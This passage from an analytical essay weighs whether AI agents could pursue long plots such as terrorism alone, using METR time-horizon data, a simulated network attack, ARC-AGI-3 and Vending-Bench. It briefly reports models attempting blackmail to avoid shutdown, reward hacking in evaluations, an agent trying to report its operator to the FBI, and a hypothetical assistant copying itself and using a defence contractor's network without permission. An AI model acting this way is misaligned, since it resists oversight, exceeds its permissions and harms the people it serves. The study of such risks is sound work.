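The note's reading list includes Alexander Blanchard and Jonathan Hall's *Terrorism and Autonomous Weapon Systems: Future Threat or Science Fiction?* (2023). Autonomous weapons are a useful comparison. Cook and colleagues define them as machines that search for, select and engage targets without human intervention. Such a weapon carries out its task autonomously, but whoever launches it has already decided what it is for, so it belongs with agents under orders, even if nobody could call it back.

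Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, argue that AI systems can count as independent actors without general intelligence. A system given a task pursues its own version of it and makes many decisions that no human reviews. Its goals come from its training, its instructions, the user's request and its stored memories, and no one fully controls the mixture. Arbel and colleagues say none of this depends on consciousness. They also mention experiments in which models attempted blackmail to avoid being shut down.

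This is a good argument that a system's goals can differ from its user's, but it doesn't show that the system has a lasting project of its own. Arbel and colleagues are unsure where to look for one. They imagine a householder who lets an assistant improve a slow internet connection. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself and brings in other companies' agents, and the home ends up using a defence contractor's network without permission. By the time anyone asks, some of the agents no longer exist and no one can say which of them decided what. A human plotter has one body and one memory, so it is clear whose intention is in question, but a group of agents might share a goal or have competing ones.

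### Whether any of this affects the danger

An AI agent does not need real intentions to cause harm. A chess program can win whether or not it wants to, and a competent enough system could achieve harmful goals in the same way. Shanahan and his colleagues accept this. They point out that an agent with access to email or a bank account can take real actions while playing a role, and that a user who lost money would find little comfort in knowing that the agent was only role-playing.

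But some versions of the question matter in practice. Carlsmith contrasts nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread, with an AI system that pursues power. An agent that plans towards an outcome may look for another route when someone blocks the first, and it may treat the people who want to stop it as one more obstacle. Researchers can observe whether it does this without settling whether the system has a mind. Dennett's account and the behavioural test both focus on this kind of evidence.

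Sceptics reasonably reply that if a language model holds no stable aims, someone has to supply them, and the danger then comes from people who use AI rather than from AI itself. Aims that come from a character the model is playing may vanish when the text changes, and AI agents have lost coherence over long runs even on harmless work. This is a strong objection to the idea that an AI system could carry out terrorist acts independently. A motive may be easy to produce, because a model that can play any character can presumably play one with a political cause, but keeping that character and cause in place for months with nobody maintaining them is much harder.

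The reply is a much weaker reason to rule out an agent that follows a person's orders. The person may have to supply the aim only once, because the scaffold can store the instruction in a file and put it back into the context window at every turn. The model doesn't have to remember the goal or have a motive of its own to pursue it. Whether the system can act on the instruction for long enough depends on its abilities.

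Whether such a system has goals also affects how it might be stopped. Arbel and colleagues argue that the law could deter AI agents as it deters companies, because a competent agent will avoid harmful behaviour if the penalty would set back its goals. They propose companies run by AIs and owned by people, so that the penalty falls on something with lasting goals and property to lose. This would work only if the strong view of AI goals is right. If the aim is only an instruction that somebody wrote, the system has nothing to lose, and the law has to deter the person who wrote it.

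## Tests of long tasks in software and cyber

A scaffold can repeat an instruction to a model at every turn, but the agent still has to do the work. The best measurements of how much work an agent can do by itself come from computing, where a program can often check the result within seconds and failure harms nobody. These tests give evidence about persistence, planning and reliability, but they are a poor guide to physical action or dealing with people.

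The most widely used measure comes from METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) observed that agents often had the skills and knowledge for each step but struggled to string many steps together. The agents could not reliably do even fairly low-skilled computer work, such as that of a remote assistant. METR therefore measured the length of the tasks that agents can finish, defining length as the time a person needs for the same task.

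### How METR measures a time horizon

METR first times people on the tasks. For most tasks, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity to work as fast as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools that the AI agents get. These professionals have about five years of experience on average. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the people who finished it. If three people take one, two and four hours, the length is two hours, the cube root of 1 × 2 × 4.

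METR then combines a model with a scaffold, adjusts the resulting agent on a small set of practice tasks, and runs it on the main set. The agent makes six separate attempts at each task, each with a limit on tokens and time. Reviewers look for reward hacking, in which an agent gets a good score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task, and correct the scores where they find it.

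This produces a success rate for every task. METR relates these rates to the logarithm of the human time, so that each doubling in length counts equally, and fits an S-shaped logistic curve. One way to write the curve is

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵏ).

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, and P(t) is the agent's predicted chance of success. METR fits h and k to the results. When t equals h, P is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The value of k determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the task length at which P is 0.8, where (t/h)ᵏ is one quarter.

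Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of 16 hours and an 80% horizon of 4 hours. Since 4 is a quarter of 16, k must be 1, and the formula then gives every other point on the curve.

| Success rate required | Longest task, in human working time |
|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours |
| 80% | 4 hours |
| 90% | 1 hour 47 minutes |
| 95% | 51 minutes |
| 99% | 10 minutes |

The lower rows extrapolate the curve further than METR does. METR publishes no 99% horizons because it would need many more very short tasks, and a few faulty ones could distort the estimates. Since the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates, METR expects horizons at higher success rates to grow in much the same way. Even with that growth, the horizons themselves could still be very short, as the bottom row suggests.

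### What a time horizon does not mean

A horizon of 16 hours describes how difficult a task is, measured by how long it takes a person. It does not mean that an agent can run for 16 hours before it breaks down. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they often write code in one go.

A set of separate short tasks doesn't count as a long task in METR's sense. In METR's example, a thousand one-hour maths problems are still one-hour tasks, because a thousand people could each solve one. A long task is more like repairing a complicated system, where each repair reveals a new fault that only makes sense to someone who remembers the earlier repairs.

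This affects any comparison with human plots, which can last for months but contain little work. The comparison should use the amount of connected work in a plot, which no one has measured. Comparing a 16-hour horizon with the length of a nine-month plot therefore doesn't show that the agent falls short by a factor of hundreds.

An agent's chance of success can vary widely among tasks near its 50% horizon. METR tested GPT-5, an OpenAI model from August 2025, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. The agent succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Many of its failures therefore came from lacking something the task required rather than from bad luck, and another attempt at those tasks would probably have failed too.

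METR uses completion times from people who are new to the task, more like freelance contractors than employees who know the project. Such employees would often be faster, so METR warns that an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean an agent can do a day of an experienced professional's normal work.

### How far the horizons have grown

The estimates have risen from minutes to many hours in about three years.

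| Model | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 1 hour 57 minutes to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | At least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |

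The first four rows are estimates that METR published in January 2026, before it corrected a curve-fitting mistake that March. The figures for Opus 4.6 come from Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026). Those for Mythos Preview come from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which relays a press report on METR's evaluation.

The models in the last two rows were close to the limit of what the test could measure. Of the 228 tasks in METR's suite, only 31 would take a person eight hours or more. METR had timed people on five of those and estimated the other 26. Only five tasks take 16 hours or more, according to Metavert. METR was running out of tasks that the models failed, and it needs many of these to estimate the task length at which a model fails half the time. It now labels all measurements above 16 hours unreliable.

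The estimates also depend on the choice of tasks. When METR enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. Changing the software that runs the tests had a smaller effect. The growth in time horizons is much larger than any of these uncertainties, since the lowest plausible value for Mythos Preview is over 70 times the highest for GPT-4. The rate of growth is less certain. The horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, but for models since 2024 the doubling time is 109 days with the old tasks and 89 days with the new ones.

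On 20 November 2026, METR released a harder test suite that includes tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe it in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, citing the news site The Information, reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling every 3.6 months. Those figures are secondhand and deserve some caution, but they fit the earlier trend. At that rate, the horizon would grow from 16 hours to a 40-hour working week in just under five months.

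In the same update, METR also tested judgement, and models did much worse. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of coverage by MIT Technology Review, describes two of these tasks. In one, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the tests useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Models have still improved at designing tests. METR rates newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year ago.

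Developers can train a model very effectively on problems whose answers a computer can check, because the computer can score millions of attempts. Training works much less well when success is vague or takes months to confirm, as it is for part of a terrorist plot. The terrorists whose memoirs researchers have studied constantly weighed risks that they could not look up or test.

### Criticisms of the measure

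Critics of METR's chart mostly accept the measurements but dispute what people infer from them. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects that a 50% success rate is a low bar. He argues that reliability has been the main weakness of these systems and that a chart based on this threshold does not address it. He adds that the tasks come from software development, and that real software engineers may oversee projects lasting months or years.

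His first point is correct and important here. For an agent with the curve worked out above, requiring 95% success instead of 50% shortens the longest task it can do from two working days to under an hour. But a low success rate is reassuring only where failure has serious consequences, because someone who can make ten attempts and keep the best one may be content with 50%.

Marcus also attributes much of the recent improvement to tools in the scaffold, such as programs that run and check code, rather than to the models. This distinction matters less for assessing what an agent can do than for debating how to build AI, because the scaffold is part of the agent. But it does suggest that the gains may be smaller in work that no program can check.

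Nathan Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the tasks are so artificial that we can learn almost nothing from the chart about large effects on the world. He relies partly on METR's own list of how its tasks differ from real ones. A computer can score every task, which leaves little room for open-ended work or value judgements. None of the tasks involves cooperating or competing with another agent. Few require careful use of a limited resource, and very few penalize mistakes.

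Organising a conference differs from METR's tasks in all these ways. The agent would have to negotiate the hire of a hall, stay within a budget and decide which speakers people want to hear. If it sent the wrong dates to 150 people, it could send a correction, but some would already have bought train tickets. A complex plot differs from METR's tasks in the same ways, and probably by more.

METR has measured some of this effect. In its original research, agents did worse on messier tasks. METR later found that their performance fell substantially when it judged their work as a whole instead of by an automatic score. METR's *Notes* summarises a March 2026 study of AI-written software changes that had passed the automatic tests in SWE-bench Verified, a popular set of programming problems. The software's maintainers would have rejected roughly half of these changes.

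A system that can finish a two-day programming job can evidently pursue a goal through many steps, which no system could do in 2023, so Witkin goes too far in saying that we learn almost nothing from the chart. His criticism is much stronger against using the chart's hours to predict how well systems will do other kinds of work.

### Results on real work

In 2026, AI companies began publishing figures on how often agents finish work assigned by the companies' own employees. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents succeed at the company's research tasks without human help. The rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that would take four to eight hours.

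These rates are much lower than METR's curve predicts. With the 16-hour horizon and k = 1, the formula gives 84% success on a three-hour task and 73% on a six-hour one. OpenAI's agents in October were mostly newer than the model with the 16-hour horizon, so their success rates should have been even higher.

Agents' success rates varied widely with the kind of work. They succeeded in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring the training of a model, 35% of those that involved launching it, and 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports success rates of 69% for communication tasks and 43% for building research infrastructure. Monitoring largely requires persistence, because the agent has to keep checking and report any changes. Agents seem considerably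 better at that than at building something new that has to work.

OpenAI measured its own products, so its results call for caution. It also warned that part of the improvement may reflect changes in which tasks researchers delegate, as Infobae reports in *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026). Researchers who learn what agents do well will give them more of that work, which raises the success rate, but researchers who come to trust agents may give them harder work, which lowers it. TechRadar adds that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct.

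In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the technology writer Ramez Naam used company data to estimate horizons at 80% success of about 16 minutes for OpenAI and nine minutes for Google, whose similar chart covered a single period. The OpenAI estimate is generous, because Naam raised it to allow for ambiguous or impossible tasks and faults in the agents' tools. For comparison, he reads the 80% horizon of Claude Mythos Preview on METR's chart as four hours.

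A rough check gives an answer similar to Naam's. If we treat OpenAI's two October figures as success rates on tasks of three and six hours, the logistic curve through them has a k of about 0.66. It crosses 50% at 2 hours 20 minutes and 80% at about 17 minutes. The agreement is partly luck, since Naam's method was different and a curve through only two points is sensitive to small changes in either. If the agents had completed 33% of the longer tasks instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would be 25 minutes. Still, it is hard to fit a sensible curve to those figures that has an 80% horizon of several hours.

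The low value of k means that success falls off slowly as tasks get longer, so length explains less of the difficulty than it does in METR's tests. In OpenAI's tests, agents often fail at short tasks and sometimes succeed at long ones, presumably because what a task involves matters more than how long it takes.

### Why the measures disagree

Naam concludes that charts of benchmark performance are badly misleading about what agents can do now. He estimates that the horizons people infer from benchmarks are 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. Those ratios use horizons projected for the newest models from their general test scores. Using the 4 hours that Naam reads from METR's chart instead, the ratio for OpenAI is about 15.

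Much of that difference could come from the unit of measurement. METR counts the hours a skilled newcomer would need, while the hours in OpenAI's data describe work in its own specialised field. Naam notes that an expert in the particular field could be as much as ten times faster. At ten times faster, an expert would finish a 4-hour benchmark task in 24 minutes, which isn't far from Naam's 16 minutes. Ten is the top of the range, so this probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

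The rest has to do with the tasks themselves. METR chooses tasks with clear instructions and a definite test of success, whereas an employee may hand over a half-formed task and reject the result for reasons nobody wrote down. Lee points out that people at work sometimes don't know what needs doing until they have started, and may disagree afterwards about whether they did it well.

Both measures are useful for judging a plot. METR's tests show what agents can do under good conditions, and a person giving orders could supply some of those conditions by breaking the work into clear pieces. The company data better represent an agent handling a messy situation by itself, and they include failures that nobody planned for.

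OpenAI's figures also support the distinction between working alone and helping a person. Without help, its agents failed at more than half of the tasks that were two to four hours long. Yet in an internal poll described by Infobae, 27 of 28 researchers said they would rather have the newest internal model than a mid-career human engineer plus a model from 2024. The median researcher used agents that would cost $2,400 a day at list prices. People evidently benefit greatly from a system that could not do their job, because they can give it the parts it does well and discard its bad work.

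More time and money don't fully make up for the weaknesses. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become* describes an experiment from mid-2026 in which six models tried to speed up the training of a small language model. Volunteers had already made the training over 30 times faster. Each agent could spend up to $10,000. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 sped up the training by about 1% and 1.5%, while the apparent gains of two older models were random noise. METR estimates, very roughly, that human contributors need about $2,500 of work for each 1% gain in speed.

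METR had seen a similar pattern in other tests, where agents solved simple tasks with small budgets faster than people did but fell behind as budgets and difficulty increased. The human contributors said they had spent most of their time on ideas that failed. An agent can keep trying for as long as someone pays for it, but agents, at least those built on the models of mid-2026, seem less able than those people to learn from a long series of failures.

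### A simulated attack on a network

Computer attacks are an important special case because software can carry them out without a body. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, tested agents on a simulated network attack with 32 steps. An agent completed all the steps in 3 of 10 attempts, and in 6 of 10 in later tests.

These samples are small. Three successes in 10 attempts are reasonably consistent with a true success rate of about 7% to 65%, and six in 10 with a rate of about 26% to 88%. The ranges overlap, so these attempts alone don't prove that the agents improved. They do show that a current system can complete dozens of connected steps without human help, which was in doubt when general-purpose systems still struggled with any task that had many steps.

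The simulation was easier than an attack on a well-defended network because nobody was monitoring it and responding, and agents were not penalized for actions that would normally set off an alarm. The result is therefore better evidence of technical skill than of the chance of success against active defenders. Agents have since broken into live systems, which is a different kind of evidence.

### What one mistake costs

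The calculation that gave 8% for a fifty-step project also applies to these 32 steps. If errors are independent and none are repaired, a system that is 95% reliable on each step has a 19% chance of completing them all (0.95³²). At 99% per step, the chance is 72% (0.99³²). An observer might hardly notice this difference on a single step, but it makes the whole attempt almost four times as likely to succeed.

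To complete 32 steps in 30% of attempts, an agent needs an average reliability of about 96.3% per step, and to do so in 60% of attempts it needs about 98.4%. Doubling the success rate therefore means cutting the error rate per step from about 3.7% to 1.6%. These rates count only errors the agent fails to repair, so it may make many more mistakes along the way.

Repair makes an enormous difference. Suppose an agent notices some of its failed steps and tries each of those once more, with the same chance of success as before. If p is the reliability of a single try and d is the share of errors it notices, the reliability of the step becomes

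p + (1 − p) × d × p.

With p at 95% and d at one half, this is 97.4%. The table shows the chance of getting through all 32 steps.

| Reliability of one try | No errors noticed | Half noticed and retried | All noticed and retried |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 19% | 43% | 92% |
| 99% | 72% | 85% | Over 99% |

Agents can finish long programming tasks partly because they can catch and repair their mistakes. An agent that got 95% of its actions right and could not repair errors would finish fewer than one in 25,000 tasks that took 200 actions. An agent with the same error rate that catches all its mistakes does much better than one that gets 99% of its actions right and catches none. Mistakes are particularly easy to fix in software because an agent can run its code, read the error message and try again within seconds, whereas it gets no error message when it misjudges a person's reply to an email.

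In the model, a second try is as likely to work as the first, but METR's results for GPT-5 show that this is often false. If an agent always fails at a certain kind of step, noticing the failure doesn't help it. A project that includes such a step will fail, however reliable the agent is at other steps, unless there is another route or a person who can do that part.

Restarting the whole task is another form of repair. An agent that completes the simulated attack in 3 of 10 attempts has an 83% chance of at least one success in five attempts, if the attempts are independent. In a test, a failed attempt uses some computing time and the next one begins with a fresh network. On a live network, the first failure may alert the defenders, who can then close the gaps the agent was using. The same agent could be nearly certain to succeed in a test and unlikely to succeed on a live network.

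Human plots are usually closer to the second setting. Most of the jihadist plots in START's American records ended because someone intervened, and a person under arrest cannot try again. Suppose an agent gets 95% of steps right and can repair its mistakes perfectly, but one mistake in five exposes the plan to someone who stops it. Each step then carries a 1% chance of ending the plot, so the agent succeeds at most 72% of the time over 32 steps and at most 37% over 100. It can improve those odds only by making fewer mistakes or making mistakes that nobody notices. Tests in which errors rarely have lasting consequences are least informative about this kind of reliability.

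## Tests of learning, memory and planning in unfamiliar settings

An agent that will fail if it makes more than a few mistakes has to learn a lot from each one. People learn things from experience that they can't always explain. An experienced conference organiser, for example, may book a second caterer after hearing the first hesitate on the phone, without being able to say what she noticed. An agent with fixed weights can carry lessons forward only in its context window and its notes. It has become harder to say how much this limits the agent, because results from 2026 conflict.

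### Training a model after its release

The obvious remedy would be to keep training the model while people use it. The main technical obstacle is catastrophic forgetting. The same weights encode many skills, so adjusting them to fit new material can damage old skills. A company would also have to decide whose experience should alter a model that millions of people share, and retest the model's safety after each change.

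*Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to reduce the forgetting. A model usually does a task better with a worked example in its context window. The method gives one copy of the model the example and trains a second copy, without the example, to produce similar answers. This stores the improvement in the second copy's weights, so it no longer needs the example. The second copy trains on its own answers rather than answers from another source, which helps preserve its existing abilities. In the experiments, a single model learned several skills one after another without losing the earlier ones.

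*End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (Tandon, Dalal and colleagues, December 2025) describes a model that kept training on a long text as it read. The model stored the gist in its weights instead of keeping every word available. It predicted later text about as well as a conventional model, but was much worse at recalling exact details from earlier in the text.

Both teams used models far smaller than the leading ones. Their results suggest that the obstacles to continual learning are more a matter of engineering than of principle, but customers still can't train the weights of GPT-6.2 Astra, for example. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can train it further, though they need suitable examples and enough expertise to tell whether the training helped.

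### Games with unstated rules

Learning within a single task is easier to measure. The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit, built a set of games for this purpose and describes them in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells and can use some combination of five keys, an undo button and clicks on individual cells. Nobody tells the player what the keys do or what counts as winning. The designers left out words, numbers and familiar symbols so that general knowledge would help as little as possible. The grid doesn't change until the player acts, so quick reflexes don't help.

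The first level of each game is easy and shows the player how the controls work. Later levels combine earlier rules with new ones. *VISTA* (2026) tested two models on the public games with an image-based scaffold. It describes the main demand as keeping and applying what the agent inferred on one level while adapting to the next.

Agents score higher for using fewer actions. If a typical person who finishes a level takes h actions and the agent takes a, the agent scores (h/a)² for that level, capped at 115%. An agent that takes twice as many actions as the person therefore scores 25%. ARC Prize stops the agent after 5h actions, and unfinished levels score zero. Later levels carry more weight. In a five-level game the weights are 1/15, 2/15, 3/15, 4/15 and 5/15, so an agent that matches people on the first two levels and then gets stuck scores 20%. Thinking doesn't count as an action, so a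 model can deliberate between moves for as long as the budget allows.

The human figures come from 486 members of the public in San Francisco, who made 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games. Half of the attempts lasted less than 7.4 minutes. Ten people tried each game, and ARC Prize kept only games that at least two of them solved completely. When ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100% of the games, it means that each game had some players who could solve it the first time they saw it, and most individuals would score below 100%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) uses the game logs to estimate that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

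AI systems could hardly play at first. The scores below come from a set of 55 games that ARC Prize does not publish.

| Date in 2026 | Best model so far | Score on the standard scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |

Scores did not rise steadily before July. The next models from OpenAI and Anthropic, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, scored 0.43% and 0.18%, both below the best March score, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) adds that Opus 5 completed five public games that no model had beaten.

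Part of the models' early difficulty may have come from reading the grid. *DiG-bench* (2026) imitated the logic of five public games in short strings of text, and in these versions people were no longer more efficient than Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had scored 0.4% on the original test. But five games are a small sample, and text suits a language model. ARC Prize doubts that perception was the problem. Researchers at Duke University gave Claude Opus 4.6 a scaffold with a hand-made strategy, and its score on a variant of one game rose from 0% to 97.1%. But the scaffold also let the model process its record of the game with code, which may have compensated for a weakness in perception. On another game, the model still scored 0% with the same scaffold.

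### What the scaffold lets a model remember

GPT-6 Astra has a second score from the same month. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports 62.7% on its standard scaffold and 99.9% on one that uses features OpenAI designed for its own models. The weights were the same both times, so almost all of the 37-point difference must come from what the model could remember.

On the standard scaffold, Astra carries forward only the notes it writes. The provider's scaffold also keeps the model's private reasoning from before each reply, and it condenses older material when the record grows too long. OpenAI tried these two changes on GPT-5.6 Sol in July. The official set-up at the time discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again from a list of past moves and brief notes. The set-up also dropped the oldest moves once the record passed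 175,000 characters. With both changes, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced a sixth as much output. OpenAI had an obvious interest in that result, but ARC Prize's later tests of Astra show the same pattern.

Users can set how much private reasoning Astra does before it replies. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 96.7% on the provider's scaffold with this set to "none", 34 points more than it scored on the standard scaffold with the maximum. At "none" there should have been little private reasoning for the provider's scaffold to keep, so the higher score presumably came mostly from a fuller record of the game. On the standard scaffold, Astra scored 17.5% with a low amount of reasoning but 35.2% with none. A plausible explanation is that a model without private reasoning does more of its reasoning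 in the visible reply, which the scaffold keeps.

Astra's own notes were fairly careful. It invented a compact shorthand for each game to record where the objects were, what each control did and which moves had to happen in what order. The notes still left out information it later needed, though most of this was text it had already read or written and could have included. Astra's difficulty was judging, early in an unfamiliar game, what would matter later.

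ARC Prize defends the standard scaffold as the fair way to compare companies. The Decoder reports a dispute over whether the July comparison was fair, because ARC Prize may have tested OpenAI's models through an older interface that lacked features Claude's already had. Astra's score on the standard scaffold should be compared with its predecessor's 7.8% on the same scaffold, but much of the press, including TNW by its own admission, compared the 7.8% with the 99.9%. The higher score is more useful for judging what an agent can do in the world, because anyone using the agent would pick the scaffold that works best.

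By November, the test could no longer distinguish between the leading models. ARC Prize lists GPT-6.2 at 100%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.1% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.7%. The list doesn't state the scaffolds, but it puts GPT-6 at 99.95%, so these results probably come from the providers' scaffolds and aren't comparable with the 62.7%. Models from other developers are far behind. Grok 4.7 scored 10.1%, an October version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 5.8% and Meta's Muse Spark Open 0.4%. Better scaffolds might close some of that gap, as they did for OpenAI. For now, models that anyone can download and alter seem much worse at learning unfamiliar rules than those that companies keep on their own servers.

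Astra also learned with less trial and error than people did. On the provider's scaffold, it used fewer actions than the median successful human on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The people had no notepad, which makes this result less impressive. Astra's best run cost $18,817, or about $340 a game, while a human tester cost roughly $13 a game before bonuses.

These results show that current systems can do more than repeat what they learned in training, though some suspicion is reasonable about how quickly the results came. Developers can generate thousands of similar games and train on them. The foundation believes that something like this happened with its two earlier tests, partly because a Google model used the correct colour code for the puzzles although its instructions did not mention one. The hidden games in ARC-AGI-3 make it difficult to memorise answers, but a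 model could still have had much more practice at this type of game than an ordinary person.

A bigger limitation is that the games are predictable. ARC Prize stresses that their rules never vary and their goals are fixed, and it does not claim that Astra has general intelligence. The same move in the same position always has the same effect, so a single experiment can establish a rule. One observation is less reliable in the real world, where a supplier who delivered late last week may be on time this week.

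### Comparisons with human faculties

Other researchers have tried to list the abilities that make up human intelligence and check models against the list. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, defines artificial general intelligence as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It scores models on ten equally weighted abilities taken from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a long-established psychological theory of human intelligence. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 a little under 60%.

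Neither GPT-4 nor GPT-5 got any points for long-term memory storage, which the paper defines as the ability to continually learn new information. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025), which reworks the scores, lists zeros for both models on all three parts of this ability: remembering associations, meaning and exact wording. On retrieving what they already knew, both models scored 67 out of 100 for fluency and 0 for avoiding invented facts. GPT-5 improved on GPT-4 mainly in other areas, such as holding images in working memory, where the score rose from 0 to 25.

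Equal weights mean that a complete inability to store memories lowers a system's score by only ten points. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, doubts that a system with this defect should count as generally intelligent at all, whatever its other scores, and describes long context windows and external retrieval as ways to fake persistence. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* addresses the same problem with a different kind of average. GPT-5's four working memory scores are 100, 0, 25 and 50, and their ordinary average is 43.8. A geometric mean is a root of the scores' product, so a single zero would make it zero. The paper lists 1.9, apparently because it replaces each zero with a tiny positive number.

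A geometric mean suits a project in which every ability is indispensable, but it assumes that nothing can substitute for a missing one. Judged by its memory storage alone, GPT-6 Astra should have done very badly at games that require learning over many levels, yet it beat nearly all of them when it had a good enough record of its own play. Reynolds is right that this record is a substitute for memory, but it was evidently good enough for those games.

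Google DeepMind published its own framework, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, in March 2026. It also lists ten faculties, including learning, memory, attention, social cognition and metacognition (knowing what one knows). Its main improvement is that it proposes giving the same tasks to a representative sample of adults and reporting where a system falls in their range, rather than using one standard for an educated adult. DeepMind launched it with a competition for new tests of five faculties, including learning, because it considered the existing tests of these particularly weak.

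GPT-5 is now several generations old, and a current model's profile would look different. ARC Prize gives GPT-6.2 a score of 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of static puzzles that require inferring a rule from a few examples, so it would almost certainly score higher than GPT-5 on reasoning. On storage, any model with fixed weights will score zero if the test requires the model itself to retain information after the context window is gone. If the test allows files, the score depends heavily on the scaffold.

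### Planning when the rules are known

ARC-AGI-3 requires systems to discover rules as well as plan, whereas some older tests isolate planning by stating the rules at the start. In PlanBench, which Valmeekam, Marquez and colleagues introduced in 2022, a typical problem asks for a sequence of moves that turns one arrangement of stacked blocks into another. GPT-4 solved about a third of these. When the researchers replaced words such as "pick up" with unrelated ones but kept the logic the same, it solved almost none, which suggested it had been relying on familiar text.

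This evidence was once a strong reason to think language models couldn't plan, but it weakened considerably in 2024 with OpenAI's o1-preview, one of the first models trained to reason at length before answering. Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati found that o1-preview solved 97.8% of the block problems and 52.8% of the disguised ones, but only about 24% of larger problems that needed 20 to 40 moves. In 2025, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp tested GPT-5 on harder problems from a planning competition. GPT-5 solved about as many as LAMA, a well-known conventional planning program, but still did worse when they disguised the words.

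AI systems therefore no longer have much trouble putting known steps in a workable order, and a scaffold can use a conventional program for that part. Real projects more often go wrong because the plan relies on a false belief or nobody updates it when something changes.

### Running a business for months

Simulated businesses test that kind of planning over longer periods. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), Backlund and Petersson of Andon Labs put agents in charge of a simulated vending machine. The agent starts with $500 and pays a $2 daily fee. It has to find suppliers, order stock by email, set prices and collect the takings, and it can keep notes outside its context window. The difficulty is in making thousands of simple decisions consistently, over runs that can exceed 20 million tokens.

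The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, finished with an average of $2,218 over five runs. One person with no special preparation tried the task for five hours and finished with $844, but a single human run is a very weak baseline. The model's results were also more erratic than the average suggests. In its worst run it finished with less than the $500 it started with, while the person made money.

The failures often began with small misunderstandings. An agent would assume that an order had arrived because the delivery date had come, send someone to stock the machine, find nothing there, and conclude that the business was collapsing. In one run, Claude decided to close the business, discovered that the daily fee continued, and tried to report it to the FBI as a crime. Agents rarely recovered from these episodes. Backlund and Petersson found no clear connection between the breakdowns and when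 the context window filled up, so forgetting can't fully explain them. The agent's mistaken interpretation was in the record, and the agent built on it in each new message.

A second version, released in November 2025, simulates a full year, with suppliers who try to overcharge, late deliveries and customers who want refunds. Gemini 3 Pro ended with about $5,500 on average, and in February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 reached about $8,000. Agents had become better at staying on task. Andon Labs estimates that good play could earn around $63,000, which would leave a lot of room for improvement, but that figure is calculated, and no person has achieved it in the simulation. Models released since then probably do better.

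A simulated year also requires less persistence than a real one, because the next day begins as soon as the agent ends the current one, and the whole year may pass in hours. The simulation tests whether an agent stays consistent through thousands of steps, which is the part of persistence a scaffold cannot supply just by restarting the model with the same instruction.

### Whether longer runs make failures less coherent

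The vending machine episodes look like confusion more than the pursuit of some other goal. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether this is how capable models generally fail. They repeated the same tasks many times and divided the errors into bias, the part that is the same every time, and variance, the part that changes from one attempt to the next. Their measure of incoherence is

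incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance).

Suppose a conference needs 150 lunches, and three agents each place the order many times.

| Lunches ordered | Bias² | Variance | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
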